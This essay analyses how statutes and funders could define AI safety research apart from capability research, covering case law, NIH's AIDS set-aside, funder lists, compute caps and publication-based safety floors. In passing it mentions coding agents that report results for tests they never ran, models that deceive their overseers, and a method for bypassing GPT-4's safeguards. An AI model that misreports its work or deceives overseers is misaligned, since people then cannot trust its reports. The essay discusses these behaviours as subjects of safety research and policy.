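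The scientists lost again in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012). They had also argued that funding the later research increases demand for stem cells and so encourages people to destroy more embryos. The appeals court left that argument undecided in 2011 because the district court hadn't addressed it. It rejected the argument in 2012 because Congress had not banned research that "provides an incentive" to destroy embryos. A drafter who wants a law to account for the indirect effects of research, such as capability spillover, has to put them in the text.

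The same ambiguity could be worth a lot of money to an AI developer. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model and $2 million finding out whether it deceives people. The company can count $2 million if safety research means only the deception project, but $202 million if it also includes the work that made the project possible. A safety floor needs the narrow reading. But a law that protects researchers should cover more of the preparatory work, because someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous flaws may first have to collect prompts that get past its safeguards, and protecting only the final test would leave her exposed for collecting them.

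The stem cell case was also easier because the people who extracted the cells were often not the people who used them, and the two steps could be years apart. The court declined to decide what would happen if one scientist extracted the cells with private money and then got a federal grant to study them. The equivalent would be normal at a frontier developer, which both trains its models and studies them. The law should therefore define where a project starts and ends. A project could begin with the written plan and include the training of a model only if the company made that model purely for the experiment.

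### The tenth of NIH's budget for AIDS

NIH has also had something like a safety floor. In the early 1990s it agreed with Congress to dedicate about 10% of its budget to HIV/AIDS, which came to $3 billion a year by 2015. Kaiser (2015) reported in *What does a disease deserve?* that health policy experts, lawmakers and even NIH officials were asking why the disease still got so much, two decades after US death rates from AIDS had begun to fall sharply. People had also questioned how NIH was spending the money.

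A central Office of AIDS Research decided what could stay in the AIDS budget. According to COSSA, an association of social science organisations, the office reviewed grants every year that were about to expire or come up for renewal and picked out those that no longer deserved AIDS money. In August 2015 NIH announced new priorities, including vaccines, better treatments and a cure, and the office checked the next year's renewals against them.

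It rated 242 of 832 grants (29%) as low priority, although a Science article reposted by KNUST, a Ghanaian university, gives the share as "about 20%".

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's guidance on the new priorities, *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research*, gives a better idea of what the AIDS budget might have covered before. Its low-priority examples include studies of malaria, tuberculosis or drug abuse that don't involve HIV, and basic immunology that isn't specific to HIV. NIH would no longer pay for such work with AIDS money, though good projects could still apply for other funds.

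This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a fixed share of funding partly goes to neighbouring subjects. A low rating didn't mean that somebody had mislabelled a grant, because NIH had only just set the priorities. The review covered only grants up for renewal and didn't compare AIDS with diseases that had no fixed share. Some of the general work, such as the basic immunology, may also have helped people with AIDS.

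In December 2015 NIH stopped reserving 10% of its budget for HIV/AIDS research. It also planned to redirect $65 million of that year's AIDS grants towards ending the epidemic, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the argument that AIDS still deserved a set share was "not a defensible one".

An AI law could copy the central office, because its staff did not run the research programmes. But a review at renewal would be too slow for AI, where a project may be over in months. A legislature should also give any fixed share an end date, since this one lasted more than 20 years under an informal agreement.

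### How AI safety funders write their lists

Organisations that fund AI safety research mostly use open lists and let their own staff or advisers judge the doubtful cases.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives researchers free use of a cluster of 256 advanced chips. An earlier version of its eligibility page pointed applicants to a "non-exhaustive list" of topics in machine-learning safety. Applicants could propose other subjects if they could justify the effect on safety, and the page did not explicitly exclude work that advances capability. New outside users needed a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, so another organisation had already vetted them.

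The research that CAIS supported under this approach included many clear cases of AI safety research, such as a method for bypassing the safeguards on GPT-4 and a lie detector for language models. It also included tools for spotting malicious Android apps and a dataset for finding flaws in ordinary software. ETO's definition of AI safety would probably exclude those projects, because they use AI to make other things secure. Another paper found that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that "B is A". This is useful to know, but fixing it would make language models more capable.

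The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a larger fund with a narrower subject. The institute says the fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines the scope as research that "contributes to AI alignment and control" and gives priority to two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

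The guidance refers applicants to a separate list of research priorities. Under the guidance, applicants who are unsure whether their proposal is in scope should apply and let the funder decide. Reviewers then judge relevance, feasibility, originality, practical value and the team. An independent panel assesses the full applications, and each funder in the coalition may also score them by its own criteria. Anthropic is one of the funders, so a frontier developer has some say in which safety research is funded. The guidance contains no rule against work that would also advance capability, though a reviewer could presumably mark a proposal down for it.

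Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, sets separate eligibility criteria for each research area in its call for technical AI safety research. The call also describes the threats that the research might address. This gives applicants more guidance than a single phrase like "AI alignment", and the funder can tighten the criteria for one area without changing the others. The AI company Thinking Machines relies more on judgement. The first selection criterion for its *Safety Research Grants* is relevance, meaning how directly a proposal addresses important problems.

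A US government call from 2024 is much looser. The NAIRR Pilot, which gives researchers access to public computing resources, asked for projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". One of the listed aims was to improve the "accuracy, validity, and reliability of model performance" while controlling bias. Most capability researchers could say they were improving accuracy. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) announced that the organisers might also consider other projects that fit the themes, including ones on healthcare and education.

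Loose wording may be sensible for a programme meant to give academics access to computers. Grant-makers can use it because an eligible applicant has no right to the money. They have a limited budget, compare proposals, and can turn down a weak one without proving that it breaks a rule. But a company that meets the definition in a tax law is entitled to the credit, and one that meets the definition in a safety floor has done its duty. If a drafter copies a funder's list into either kind of law, the wording will have to exclude the weak work that a funder's reviewers would reject.

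### Closed lists, open lists and exclusions

A closed list, which excludes any subject it doesn't name, gives companies and inspectors the most certainty but goes out of date quickly. A list from 2019 might well have included ways to fool image classifiers but left out AI agents that disable their own monitoring. ARI's credit would last ten years, so its list would have to cover research nobody has thought of yet. Vague phrases like "fail-safe mechanisms" would keep the list usable for longer, but they would also let more product work qualify. Letting an agency add narrow subjects, with public notice and only for future projects, would be a better way to keep the list current.

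With an open list, a new kind of safety research can qualify immediately, but somebody has to decide whether it is close enough to the listed subjects. On a tax return, the company makes that decision first, and it has a strong incentive to interpret the list broadly.

Exclusions can make either kind of list stricter. Section 41 excludes routine quality testing, and the AIDS guidance excluded immunology with no particular connection to HIV. An AI law could exclude routine operation, customer support and projects whose main measure of success is general performance. ARI's "robustness" area would then no longer cover the coding agent that finishes more tasks, but it would still cover a study of how to make an agent stop safely. The last exclusion would be the hardest to apply, because the company chooses the measure and could report a different one.

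Even a precise list lets developers favor the research that earns back the most money if every item counts equally. Suppose a developer must spend another $20 million on listed research to meet its floor. It expects to earn back 90 cents of every dollar it spends studying how people work with coding agents, because the product will sell better, but only 10 cents of every dollar it spends on deception research. The net cost would be $2 million for the coding agent research and $18 million for the deception research. Most companies would choose the coding agent research, and they wouldn't have to relabel anything.

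A limit on how much any one subject can contribute would only partly solve this. With eight subjects and a limit of a quarter each, a developer could meet the floor with the four cheapest. A law would be more effective if it left commercially attractive subjects off the list, or set a minimum for neglected ones, such as research on models that deceive their overseers. Any such minimum should expire after two or three years unless the legislature renews it, because a neglected subject can become popular.

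A safety floor or an exemption from a cap therefore needs a short closed list with exclusions, on top of the tests of purpose and method. A tax credit could start with a somewhat longer list, because a loose definition does less harm there. An open list is better for a law that protects researchers, because someone who finds a new kind of flaw in a model can't wait for an agency to list it before reporting it.

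## Testing whether the work also advances AI capability

Even a short, closed list can let in a project whose main result is a better model. A drafter could address this with an effect test, which judges the work by what it does, regardless of its subject or the company's intent. Under this test, a project counts as safety research only if it adds little or nothing to what AI systems can do. The team that wanted to predict when a coding agent was about to write faulty code, and then train the agent to finish more tasks, would fail the test however it worded its plan.

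Most of the recent effort to write such a test has come from people who want to "pace" AI, or deliberately control how fast it advances. They need to define capability research because that is what they would slow down. Two proposed definitions came out on 17 November. The next day, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out, and thought that somebody would eventually have to write bill text.

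### Capability work by default

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments that limit the compute companies spend on improving AI. They set three requirements for the definition. Cutting the compute spent on the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially. The cut must still work when companies change or redescribe their activities to avoid being covered. The definition must also be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly classify activities the same way.

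A very crude definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, meets all three. It leaves no other category into which a company could relabel a project. Westover and Sheffield start from this definition and add exceptions so that companies under a limit could use their remaining compute to improve safety. The exceptions would also let people outside the companies keep their access to the models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both of these if the definition proved too hard to apply, and the work would then count as capability work again.

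A law that restricts something normally lists what it restricts and permits the rest. IFP's outline works this way. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are risky, so a company could escape the restrictions by finding an activity that the government hadn't specified. Westover and Sheffield's approach reverses the default. A new training method that fits no existing category would count as capability research until somebody shows that it belongs in an exception. The choice of default may therefore matter more than the exact wording of the exceptions.

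Westover and Sheffield want a definition for which experts only need to agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability. They don't present the definition as a perfect measure of that help, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for one to exist. Inspectors can apply the categories without estimating effects on capability, which only the people writing the categories have to consider. For example, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka could keep disagreeing about how much learning from human feedback sped up AI, and still agree that training a general-purpose chatbot with that method isn't "narrow".

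Some mistakes are inevitable, and Westover and Sheffield would much rather count harmless work as capability research than exempt capability research as harmless. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and a 15-unit cap on capability research, and it uses four units on a project that could be classified either way. If the regulator wrongly exempts the project, the company uses 19 units on capability research, 27% more than the law allows. If the regulator wrongly counts it, the company has 11 units left for everything else under the cap, and AI progress is a little slower than the legislature intended. The second mistake is clearly better for people who want to slow AI down.

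The drawback is that a company with only 15 units will probably spend them on the projects that improve its models most, so it may first drop the safety project that the regulator misclassified.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This avoids many disputes, because a researcher who studies a tiny model on a few chips needn't prove anything. The exemption suits a limit on compute, since a small project can't use up much of the allowance or hide much. It is less suited to a law that counts staff or money, because an idea that costs almost nothing to test can still make every later training run cheaper. A drafter should also apply the exemption's threshold to the combined compute of a company's small projects. Otherwise a company could divide one large programme into 1,000 pieces that are each small enough to be exempt.

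### What "narrow" could mean

A statute would have to define "narrow", which could reasonably refer to the subject of the work or to the range of uses for its result.

The reading based on subject would let too much work qualify. "Stopping the model from giving out nerve agent recipes" is a narrow subject, but a company could pursue it by retraining its flagship model on millions of difficult conversations, which might improve the model's judgement in general. Under the reading based on results, the inspector would look at what the project produced. A classifier that only recognises requests for nerve agents would count as narrow, but a better flagship model would not, even if the company was trying to solve a narrow problem.

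Dangerous-capability tests are harder to classify because engineers can also train models on them. A drafter could exempt building and running a test if the company keeps the tasks out of training. The company's records of its training data would show whether it complied.

The exception for products has a similar problem. A coding agent is made for one profession, so it may look as narrow as a chatbot adjusted to a bank's house style, but that profession includes the engineers who build AI. An improvement that the company makes for its customers could immediately speed up its own capability research. To meet Westover and Sheffield's first requirement, the exception would have to exclude products that the developer's researchers use in their own work.

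### "Any", "minimal" or "large" effects

The other definition from 17 November is part of the plan to cap capability research. Larsen and Dean define capability compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also helps safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI models inside the company to do any of these. A coding agent that writes scripts for a capability team would therefore count, as would the team's own experiments. Larsen commented on a draft of Westover and Sheffield's post, so the two definitions aren't independent. They still differ, because Westover and Sheffield classify kinds of activity, while Larsen and Dean classify compute by its effects.

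Taken literally, "any" positive effect on capability would cover almost everything, even a safety team finding a bug in the company's shared training code. But Larsen and Dean use less strict wording elsewhere in the proposal. They define "non-capabilities R&D" as research compute with "minimal" side effects on capability, and they count a company's internal use of its own models as safety work if it has no "significant" side effects on capability. They also write that the exact definition doesn't matter much as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that have "large" side effects.

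Suppose a study of how models represent lies also produces a way to cut a training run's compute by 1%. The effect is positive, and it seems minimal as a percentage, but on a $1 billion run it is worth $10 million. Whether the study counts as capability research depends on which of the four words a regulator applies, and the company and the regulator would choose different ones.

Larsen and Dean say that they can't give a crisp definition, that there are many edge cases, and that they published quickly without much confidence in any single detail. They want public reports on compute use whether or not anyone enforces a cap, and loose wording does less harm in those reports because readers can allow for a doubtful category. But a company that faces a fine needs to know which word applies. A drafter who wants a threshold of "minimal" should use only that word and define it with a number or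 a procedure.

### The draft AI Transparency and Innovation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, takes a third approach, defining "frontier AI research and development" as activity intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive, diverse data "with the express or foreseeable aim" of giving them a wide range of intellectual abilities. Those abilities must be comparable to or better than a typical person's.

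Training a new flagship model plainly fits. Refining it with human feedback probably fits too, since that is part of training it. Building a small lie detector probably doesn't, because a detector can't do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Training a large model to deceive people, so that colleagues can practise catching it, may or may not fit. The team wants the model only for experiments, but it must be capable for the experiments to be realistic.

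Ball wrote the definition to help decide which developers must publish a safety framework, not to settle such cases. The requirement applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over the previous 36 months, counting only costs "predominantly attributable" to frontier research. A company that spends $5 billion exceeds that threshold whether or not $300 million of safety work counts. A company under a cap would contest every dollar of that $300 million, so disputes over the definition would be much more common.

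The word "foreseeable" is still worth borrowing because it lets a regulator judge a project by what a competent developer would have expected when the work began. The regulator doesn't have to prove what the company privately wanted, as a pure purpose test would require, or wait to see the project's results.

| Source | What counts as capability research | What an inspector would look at | What the definition is for |
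| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westover and Sheffield | Everything outside the exceptions | The kind of activity | Limiting compute |
| Larsen and Dean | Research compute with a positive effect on capability, from "any" to more than "minimal" | The effect of the compute | Public reports and a cap |
| IFP | Only the automated research that the government specifies | The kind of activity, and whether it has passed a threshold | Moving resources elsewhere |
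| Ball | Training broadly able models | The stated or foreseeable aim | Deciding who must publish a safety framework |

### Measuring the effect with benchmarks

None of these definitions includes a measurement. The obvious one to add comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested whether safety benchmarks track general capability and found that about half closely do. A law could exclude any project whose measure of success rises and falls with general capability across existing models.

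This would take little work, because an agency could calculate the correlations once a year and publish a list. It would catch a company that reported better scores on a hard science exam as progress in safety. But a project that made models more truthful without making them more knowledgeable would still fail if the standard truthfulness test also rewarded knowledge. A project could also pass even though it advanced capability. For example, a team could reduce the number of successful jailbreaks, which isn't closely tied to capability, with a training method that also made the model much better at mathematics.

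Measuring a method's effect on capability requires training two copies of a model with the same data and compute, one with the method and one without, and comparing them on capability benchmarks. Suppose the copy with the method solves 63% of a set of coding problems and the other solves 62%. If repeated runs without the method range from 61% to 63%, the difference could easily be chance, and detecting an effect that small would take many more runs. Doing this with a flagship model would cost more than most safety projects. Testing a small model is affordable, but an effect that appears there may vanish or grow in a large one.

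The law would also have to stop the developer from choosing the benchmarks. Otherwise the developer could pick tests on which both copies already score nearly 100%, or average 20 tests so that a big improvement in one hardly shows. An outside evaluator could choose the tests after training ends and keep some of them secret. The tests should include skills used in AI research, since those are the main concern of a law that caps capability research.

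Even a perfect comparison of a model with and without the safety work would give the wrong answer for some useful projects. Suppose a team trains a coding agent to stop reporting results for tests it never ran. The agent now has to run the tests, so it finds its own mistakes and completes more tasks correctly, and the honesty training raises its benchmark score. The comparison also can't be applied to an interpretability paper on how a model does arithmetic, because the research doesn't change the model and so leaves no second version to compare.

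### Estimating the developer's gain

A regulator could instead estimate how much the developer would gain from using the results. One practical measure is the extra compute the developer would otherwise have needed for the same gain.

Suppose a safety project uses 2 million chip-hours and produces a technique that saves 1% on the company's next big training run, which would have taken 500 million. The company saves 5 million chip-hours, two and a half times what the project used, so it would have had good reason to do the project without any law. If the project had used 20 million chip-hours to produce the same technique, the savings would have been only a quarter of what it used. A legislature could set a limit, for instance by counting a project towards a required minimum of safety research only if its expected savings are less than half the chip-hours it uses.

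The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the future. If the company uses the trick in ten runs of the same size, it saves 50 million chip-hours instead of 5 million. If another team was about to find the trick anyway, only the runs in the meantime should count. Christiano and Habryka couldn't settle this same question of what other people would have done.

A law that sets a floor would need an estimate of the developer's own gain, which indicates whether the developer would have done the work anyway, while a law that sets a cap would need an estimate of the gain to everyone who builds AI. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which argues against another kind of regulation, Westover (2026) points out that others may steal a company's algorithmic discoveries if its security is poor, even if it never releases a dangerous model. A trick worth 5 million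 chip-hours to one company could be worth several times that once its competitors have it.

Safety work can also advance capability indirectly, through revenue. A chatbot that makes fewer dangerous mistakes may attract subscribers, and the developer can spend their money on chips for capability research. Almost any improvement eventually advances capability this way, so a workable law would have to count only direct technical gains, even though revenue may be the developer's largest benefit.

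These measurements cover only half of a full effect test, because a project that has no effect on capability may have no effect on safety either. A developer could meet a floor with harmless, pointless experiments. Under a cap this hardly matters, since pointless work doesn't speed anything up. In an economic model, Gan measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces the later risk of catastrophe, so that a fixed amount of knowledge halves the risk at every later moment, but nobody knows how to measure that for a single paper. A floor would therefore still need the tests of purpose and method to keep out useless work.

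### Effects that appear years later

Christiano began working on human feedback at OpenAI in 2017, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. If a safety floor had existed in 2018, OpenAI would have needed to know that year whether the research counted. Nobody could have measured an effect that was mostly four years away and depended on a product that didn't exist. A regulator who waited for the evidence would have had to reopen five years of returns and penalise OpenAI for guessing wrong.

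Some later effects are easy to handle. Larsen and Dean set apart the compute used to serve customers if the company later trains on their conversations, either directly or in paraphrase. A conversation that looked like ordinary business in March can turn out in June to have been used to train a new model, but the company can find this in its own logs within months. No such log exists for a finding that spreads through papers, job changes and word of mouth.

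A tax law could take back a credit if the developer later used the research to build a more capable model. Officials would not have to predict how the research would be used, but the rule could penalize developers for using safety research at all. If a team found a training method that made models both more honest and somewhat more capable, the company would have to repay the credit as soon as it used the method in a product, so it might not use the method.

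A fairer rule would judge each project by the capability gain foreseeable at the start, and use later evidence only for later projects. An agency with outside technical staff could review a sample of finished work every year or two to see which kinds had improved the companies' models. If it found that research on one type of feedback had mostly done so, new projects of that type would stop qualifying the next year, but earlier ones would keep their status. Developers would supply the records and run the paired comparisons, and outside evaluators would choose the tests. The agency would still have to guess about new kinds of research, but companies would know the rule before they spent the money.

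A law could also have experts judge each project separately. Westover opposes a similar approach for whole models, in which auditors would decide whether a company had shown a model to be safe. He argues that such judgements would be complicated and unprincipled, and that it is hard to write guidance or legislation around them. Because the pressure to keep going would be strong, he expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Predicting how a research project will affect future models doesn't seem any easier than judging whether a model is safe.

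Lifland and colleagues see more promise in case-by-case judgement, at least for assessing a company's overall risk. They would consider it ideal if it were run well. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, which no simple category would reward. But the researchers recognise that subjective assessment gives a malicious or incompetent government more room to do harm. The same risk would arise if an official could decide, project by project, which of a company's safety teams were really doing capability research.

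### What spillover does to a fixed commitment

All this measurement would be expensive and might not improve a law much. Gan's model of how a developer divides its compute partly addresses that concern. It suggests that a regulator would benefit more from knowing whether safety work advances capability than from knowing how well the safety work succeeds.

In the model, a single developer goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the developer using half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed by about 29%. A regulator chooses the shares of compute that make a catastrophe least likely, without reducing customers' service beyond a set limit or delaying any stage of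 AI progress by more than 12 months.

The regulator has to commit to fixed shares without knowing how safety research works. Gan tries 13 possibilities. In ten, safety research doesn't advance capability, though it may be much less productive than expected, lose some of its value on stronger models, or leave some danger after the 18 months. In the other three, each unit of compute used for safety research also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit used for capability research.

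Without spillover, the probability of catastrophe under a rule fixed early is always within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest that a fully informed regulator could have reached with the same kind of rule. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the probability under the main rule is still about 97%, but no other affordable rule of that kind would have lowered it.

With spillover, the gap between the fixed rule and the informed choice can reach 5.9 points when customers can lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have had over the 18 months and can use any compute that capability research frees at the end. Telling the regulator in advance whether spillover exists closes the gap completely, but telling it whether safety research is weak doesn't narrow it.

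The gap comes mostly from a missed opportunity rather than from harm done by spillover. Under the fixed rule, adding spillover alone raises the probability of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%. Spillover also brings better AI sooner, which in this model benefits customers. An informed regulator would use that benefit to offset the cost of more safety research, lowering the probability to about 53%. A legislature that wanted to slow AI for its own sake wouldn't count the faster progress as a benefit.

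The model does show how spillover could weaken a slowdown. When customers can lose much more service, Gan's fixed rule cuts capability research from 50% to 36.5% of compute and raises safety research to 41.5%. For a given model and date, capability research then runs at about 85% of its normal speed with no spillover, and at about 94% with spillover of a fifth. More than half of the slowdown is therefore lost, even though the developer has labelled every chip-hour honestly.

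These results depend on strong assumptions. Gan assumes the figure of a fifth rather than measuring it, and applies it to all safety research alike, so the model can't show how much a law would gain by excluding only the projects with the most spillover. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and can enforce the shares, and that the developer has no aims of its own. Rivals are represented only by the 12-month limit on delay. The model's main figure for the probability of catastrophe at full speed, 75%, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. Information about spillover is also free and perfectly accurate in the model, unlike anything a benchmark comparison could produce. The results are a good reason to look for evidence of spillover, but they don't justify trusting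 a weak measurement of it.

### Does a strict test exclude the most useful work?

The main objection to an effect test is that research that helps with real models also tends to improve them in other ways. A law that excludes any research that also advances capability may cover only the least important safety research.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards directly solving problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, with experiments to check its progress. A team that works this way seems more likely to produce something a product team can use than one that takes apart a toy model, so the toy model project would be easier to defend under a strict effect test.

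Daniel Tan suggested in May 2026 that AI companies probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can never publish because it is too close to their capability secrets. His example was post-training, the stage in which a company turns a raw text predictor into a product. He was speculating, and outsiders can't easily check. But if he is right, much of the alignment research that companies find most useful would fail a test that excluded research with "any" effect on capability.

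Under a cap, a company may still use its allowance for research that fails the test. But this helps only if the company chooses that research over projects that improve its models more.

A better argument for excluding work that also advances capability, at least from a spending floor, is that companies already have a reason to do safety work that pays for itself, so the law should require the rest. If a developer expects to earn back $1.20 for every dollar it spends on more honest coding agents, it will probably fund that work anyway, and excluding it from the floor loses little. The argument is weaker for research that earns back 60 cents on the dollar. The company won't fund that research voluntarily, and a strict test would give the company no credit for it, even if the research would prevent a great deal of harm.

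This suggests limiting spillover into capability rather than banning it. For a spending floor, the law could count research with modest foreseeable gains and exclude research if the developer could expect the gains to cover most of its cost. The same limit could work for a tax credit, where mistakes matter less.

A cap needs a stricter test because modest effects add up. Suppose a company under a 15% cap moves 30% of its compute into exempt safety research. If that research has the spillover Gan assumes, it contributes as much to capability as another six percentage points of compute would, and the company is effectively at 21%. Westover and Sheffield's default makes sense here, even though some good safety projects would have to compete for compute under the cap. Lifland and colleagues note that advancing capability when it is safe to do so leaves more time to use capable AI for safety research.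 That benefit is relevant to where the cap should be set, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular project is exempt.

A law that protects researchers should not test whether their work also advances AI capability. Someone who reports a way to make a model fail has usually also told the developer how to make it work better, so such a test would give researchers less protection the more useful their reports were.

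## Requiring publication instead of judging content

Every test so far requires someone to judge what kind of research a project is. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a safety floor that would count work only if the developer made the results public. Auditors would check that a company had published its work, and would mostly not have to decide whether the work was about safety. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, think a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about their own work and most of it will probably mix the two.

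### How the floor would work

The floor would begin at about 5% of a developer's compute. Lifland and colleagues wanted a share small enough that little would go wrong even if companies used all of it for capability research.

The developer would have to publish the results of everything it ran on that compute, along with the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture (the design of its network). Researchers who wanted to hold back more could appeal to outside auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and would have instructions to make sure the developer published any capability progress.

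The government would adjust these rules until the floor seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor to around 25% of compute. Under the full plan, companies would also use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves 5% for everything else. The rules would matter far more at that stage, because a developer that managed to spend its whole safety share on capability research would be putting 30% of its compute into that research instead of 5%.

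A developer could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. The law would then need a definition of a qualifying nonprofit, which the proposal doesn't include. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the nonprofits would have to publish. Without such rules, a developer could donate compute to a friendly nonprofit and get useful capability research in return. Nonprofits might also struggle to use so much compute. The Center for AI Safety's cluster has 256 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer owns.

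### Would publication deter capability research?

Lifland and colleagues argue that a company would have little reason to do capability research on compute covered by the rule, because it would pay the full cost of the compute and share the benefits with all its competitors. Outsiders could also read what it published and notice any flagrant abuse.

The weak point is that a company under a compute floor has to spend the compute on published research whatever it studies, so it saves nothing by avoiding capability research. It will compare what it gains from a published capability project with what it gains from a published safety project.

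Suppose four developers of equal size compete, and one of them could find a trick that would save each of them $10 million on training. If it publishes the trick, it saves $10 million, but its three rivals save $30 million in total, which they can use to win customers. If every dollar a rival saves costs the finder 20 cents in lost business, the finder loses $6 million and comes out $4 million ahead. At 40 cents, it loses $12 million and ends up $2 million worse off than if it had never found the trick. If it could instead do a safety project worth $1 million to it, after subtracting any business lost to rivals' gains, it would choose the capability project at 20 cents and the safety project at 40 cents.

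So the argument works if a rival's gain hurts the company enough. Competition among frontier developers is intense, so the argument probably has some force, but it has not always held. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recalls that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which describe how a model's abilities grow with compute and data. Both companies published this capability research voluntarily. They may have wanted recruits and prestige, and there was not yet much of a chatbot market to lose. Companies have since become much more secretive, which suggests that they now worry more about what their rivals would learn.

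### When a developer would still gain

The proposal sets no deadline for publication, so a company could start using a new training technique in January and not publish it until July. Six months is a long time in this industry. Lifland and colleagues estimate the entire American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, warns on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a small initial lead could quickly become an overwhelming one if AI progress accelerates steeply enough. The law could address this by barring a company from using a result in its own models until it has published it.

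Tacit knowledge is harder to deal with. The people who ran an experiment remember which settings were fragile and which obvious improvements failed, and their code may depend on internal tools. Requiring companies to publish failed runs would help, but a rival would still need time to get the method working.

Some findings are also worth much more to a large developer than to a small one. A method that cuts training costs by 1% saves a hundred times as much on a $1 billion run as on a $10 million run. If a method works only at a scale where two or three companies train models, publishing it benefits only those companies, and the largest of them might be happy to publish it.

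Lifland and colleagues want companies to publish the "outputs" of their safety compute, but don't say whether these include the weights of models trained with it. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless. But if a company may keep them secret, it could use safety compute to train its next product, publish a paper and most of the code, and sell the model. The law should let companies withhold a model's weights but forbid them to sell that model or use it to build others.

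Even a perfect deterrent against capability research wouldn't make a company do useful safety research. The company could run old models through publicly available safety tests thousands of times, publish every result and meet the floor. A drafter could prevent some of this by keeping a light version of the purpose and method tests that requires the company to write and publish a plan for each project. Outside researchers could then point out if a project's question already had an answer.

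### Research on models that nobody uses

Lifland and colleagues raise another problem with their own idea. If companies had to publish everything about their safety experiments, they might not want to use their production code and algorithms in them, for fear of leaking secrets. Their safety teams would study older or simpler models instead. A detector for a coding agent's false reports might work well on last year's model but fail on the one customers use. And if Daniel Tan is right that companies have alignment research too close to their capability secrets to publish, that research would either not count toward the floor or stop.

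The redactions are meant to solve this, but each one also weakens the deterrent. Suppose a company reports that a new training method makes its models more honest and more capable, but redacts the architecture. A rival may be unable to use the method without knowing the architecture. The auditors would then have to decide whether the redacted part contained capability progress, a judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary. They would still have fewer projects to judge. If researchers asked for extra redactions in a tenth of their projects, the auditors would only have to judge that tenth.

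Lifland and colleagues describe an alternative that they consider competitive with their own version. The company would keep its safety research private, and auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. The government would adjust the floor based on that estimate. Lifland and colleagues don't specify whether the floor would go up or down. A government might raise it to make up for the diluted safety work, or lower it to limit the capability gains.

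| Version | What the developer publishes | What auditors decide | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish everything | All code and results, including intermediate ones | Whether anything is missing | Safety teams avoid production models |
| Publish with redactions | All results and most code | Which redactions to allow | A redaction can hide capability research |
| Auditors judge content | Nothing | Whether the work is safety research, and what the company gains from it | Experts disagree about the gains |

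The rival version has the considerable advantage of letting safety teams work on the newest models. But it depends on the kind of estimates that Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka couldn't agree on, and it limits the research to a few readers. According to the post on Planned Obsolescence, METR had to show that each question it asked companies for its *Frontier Risk Report* was clearly linked to the risk of misaligned models. The companies could redact the answers as they saw fit, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss all of them. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised a whole set of new considerations. If outsiders can't examine a safety method, it is likely to contain mistakes they would have found.

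Publication with redactions seems the better choice for a floor of around 5%, where a failure would do little damage and would show how often companies need secrecy. The case is much less clear at 25%. The choice might then depend on whether the pilot had produced research on current models or old ones.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The US government has used publication to define a category of research for more than 40 years. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet bloc was getting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study found that a significant amount of technology had leaked, but that universities and open publication had contributed little to the leakage. President Reagan then issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering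 Information*, in 1985.

The directive defines "fundamental research" as basic and applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It contrasts this with proprietary research and industrial development, which companies and governments ordinarily keep private. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that thinks a federally funded project needs secrecy must classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

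This definition has had its largest practical effect in export control. Showing controlled technology to a foreign student in California can count as exporting it to the student's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Stanford's guide *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025) explains that NSDD-189 is meant to free fundamental research from these restrictions, but that limits on sharing the results can disqualify a project. An administrator can therefore check whether a project might be disqualified by looking for a contract clause that restricts publication, without having to understand the research.

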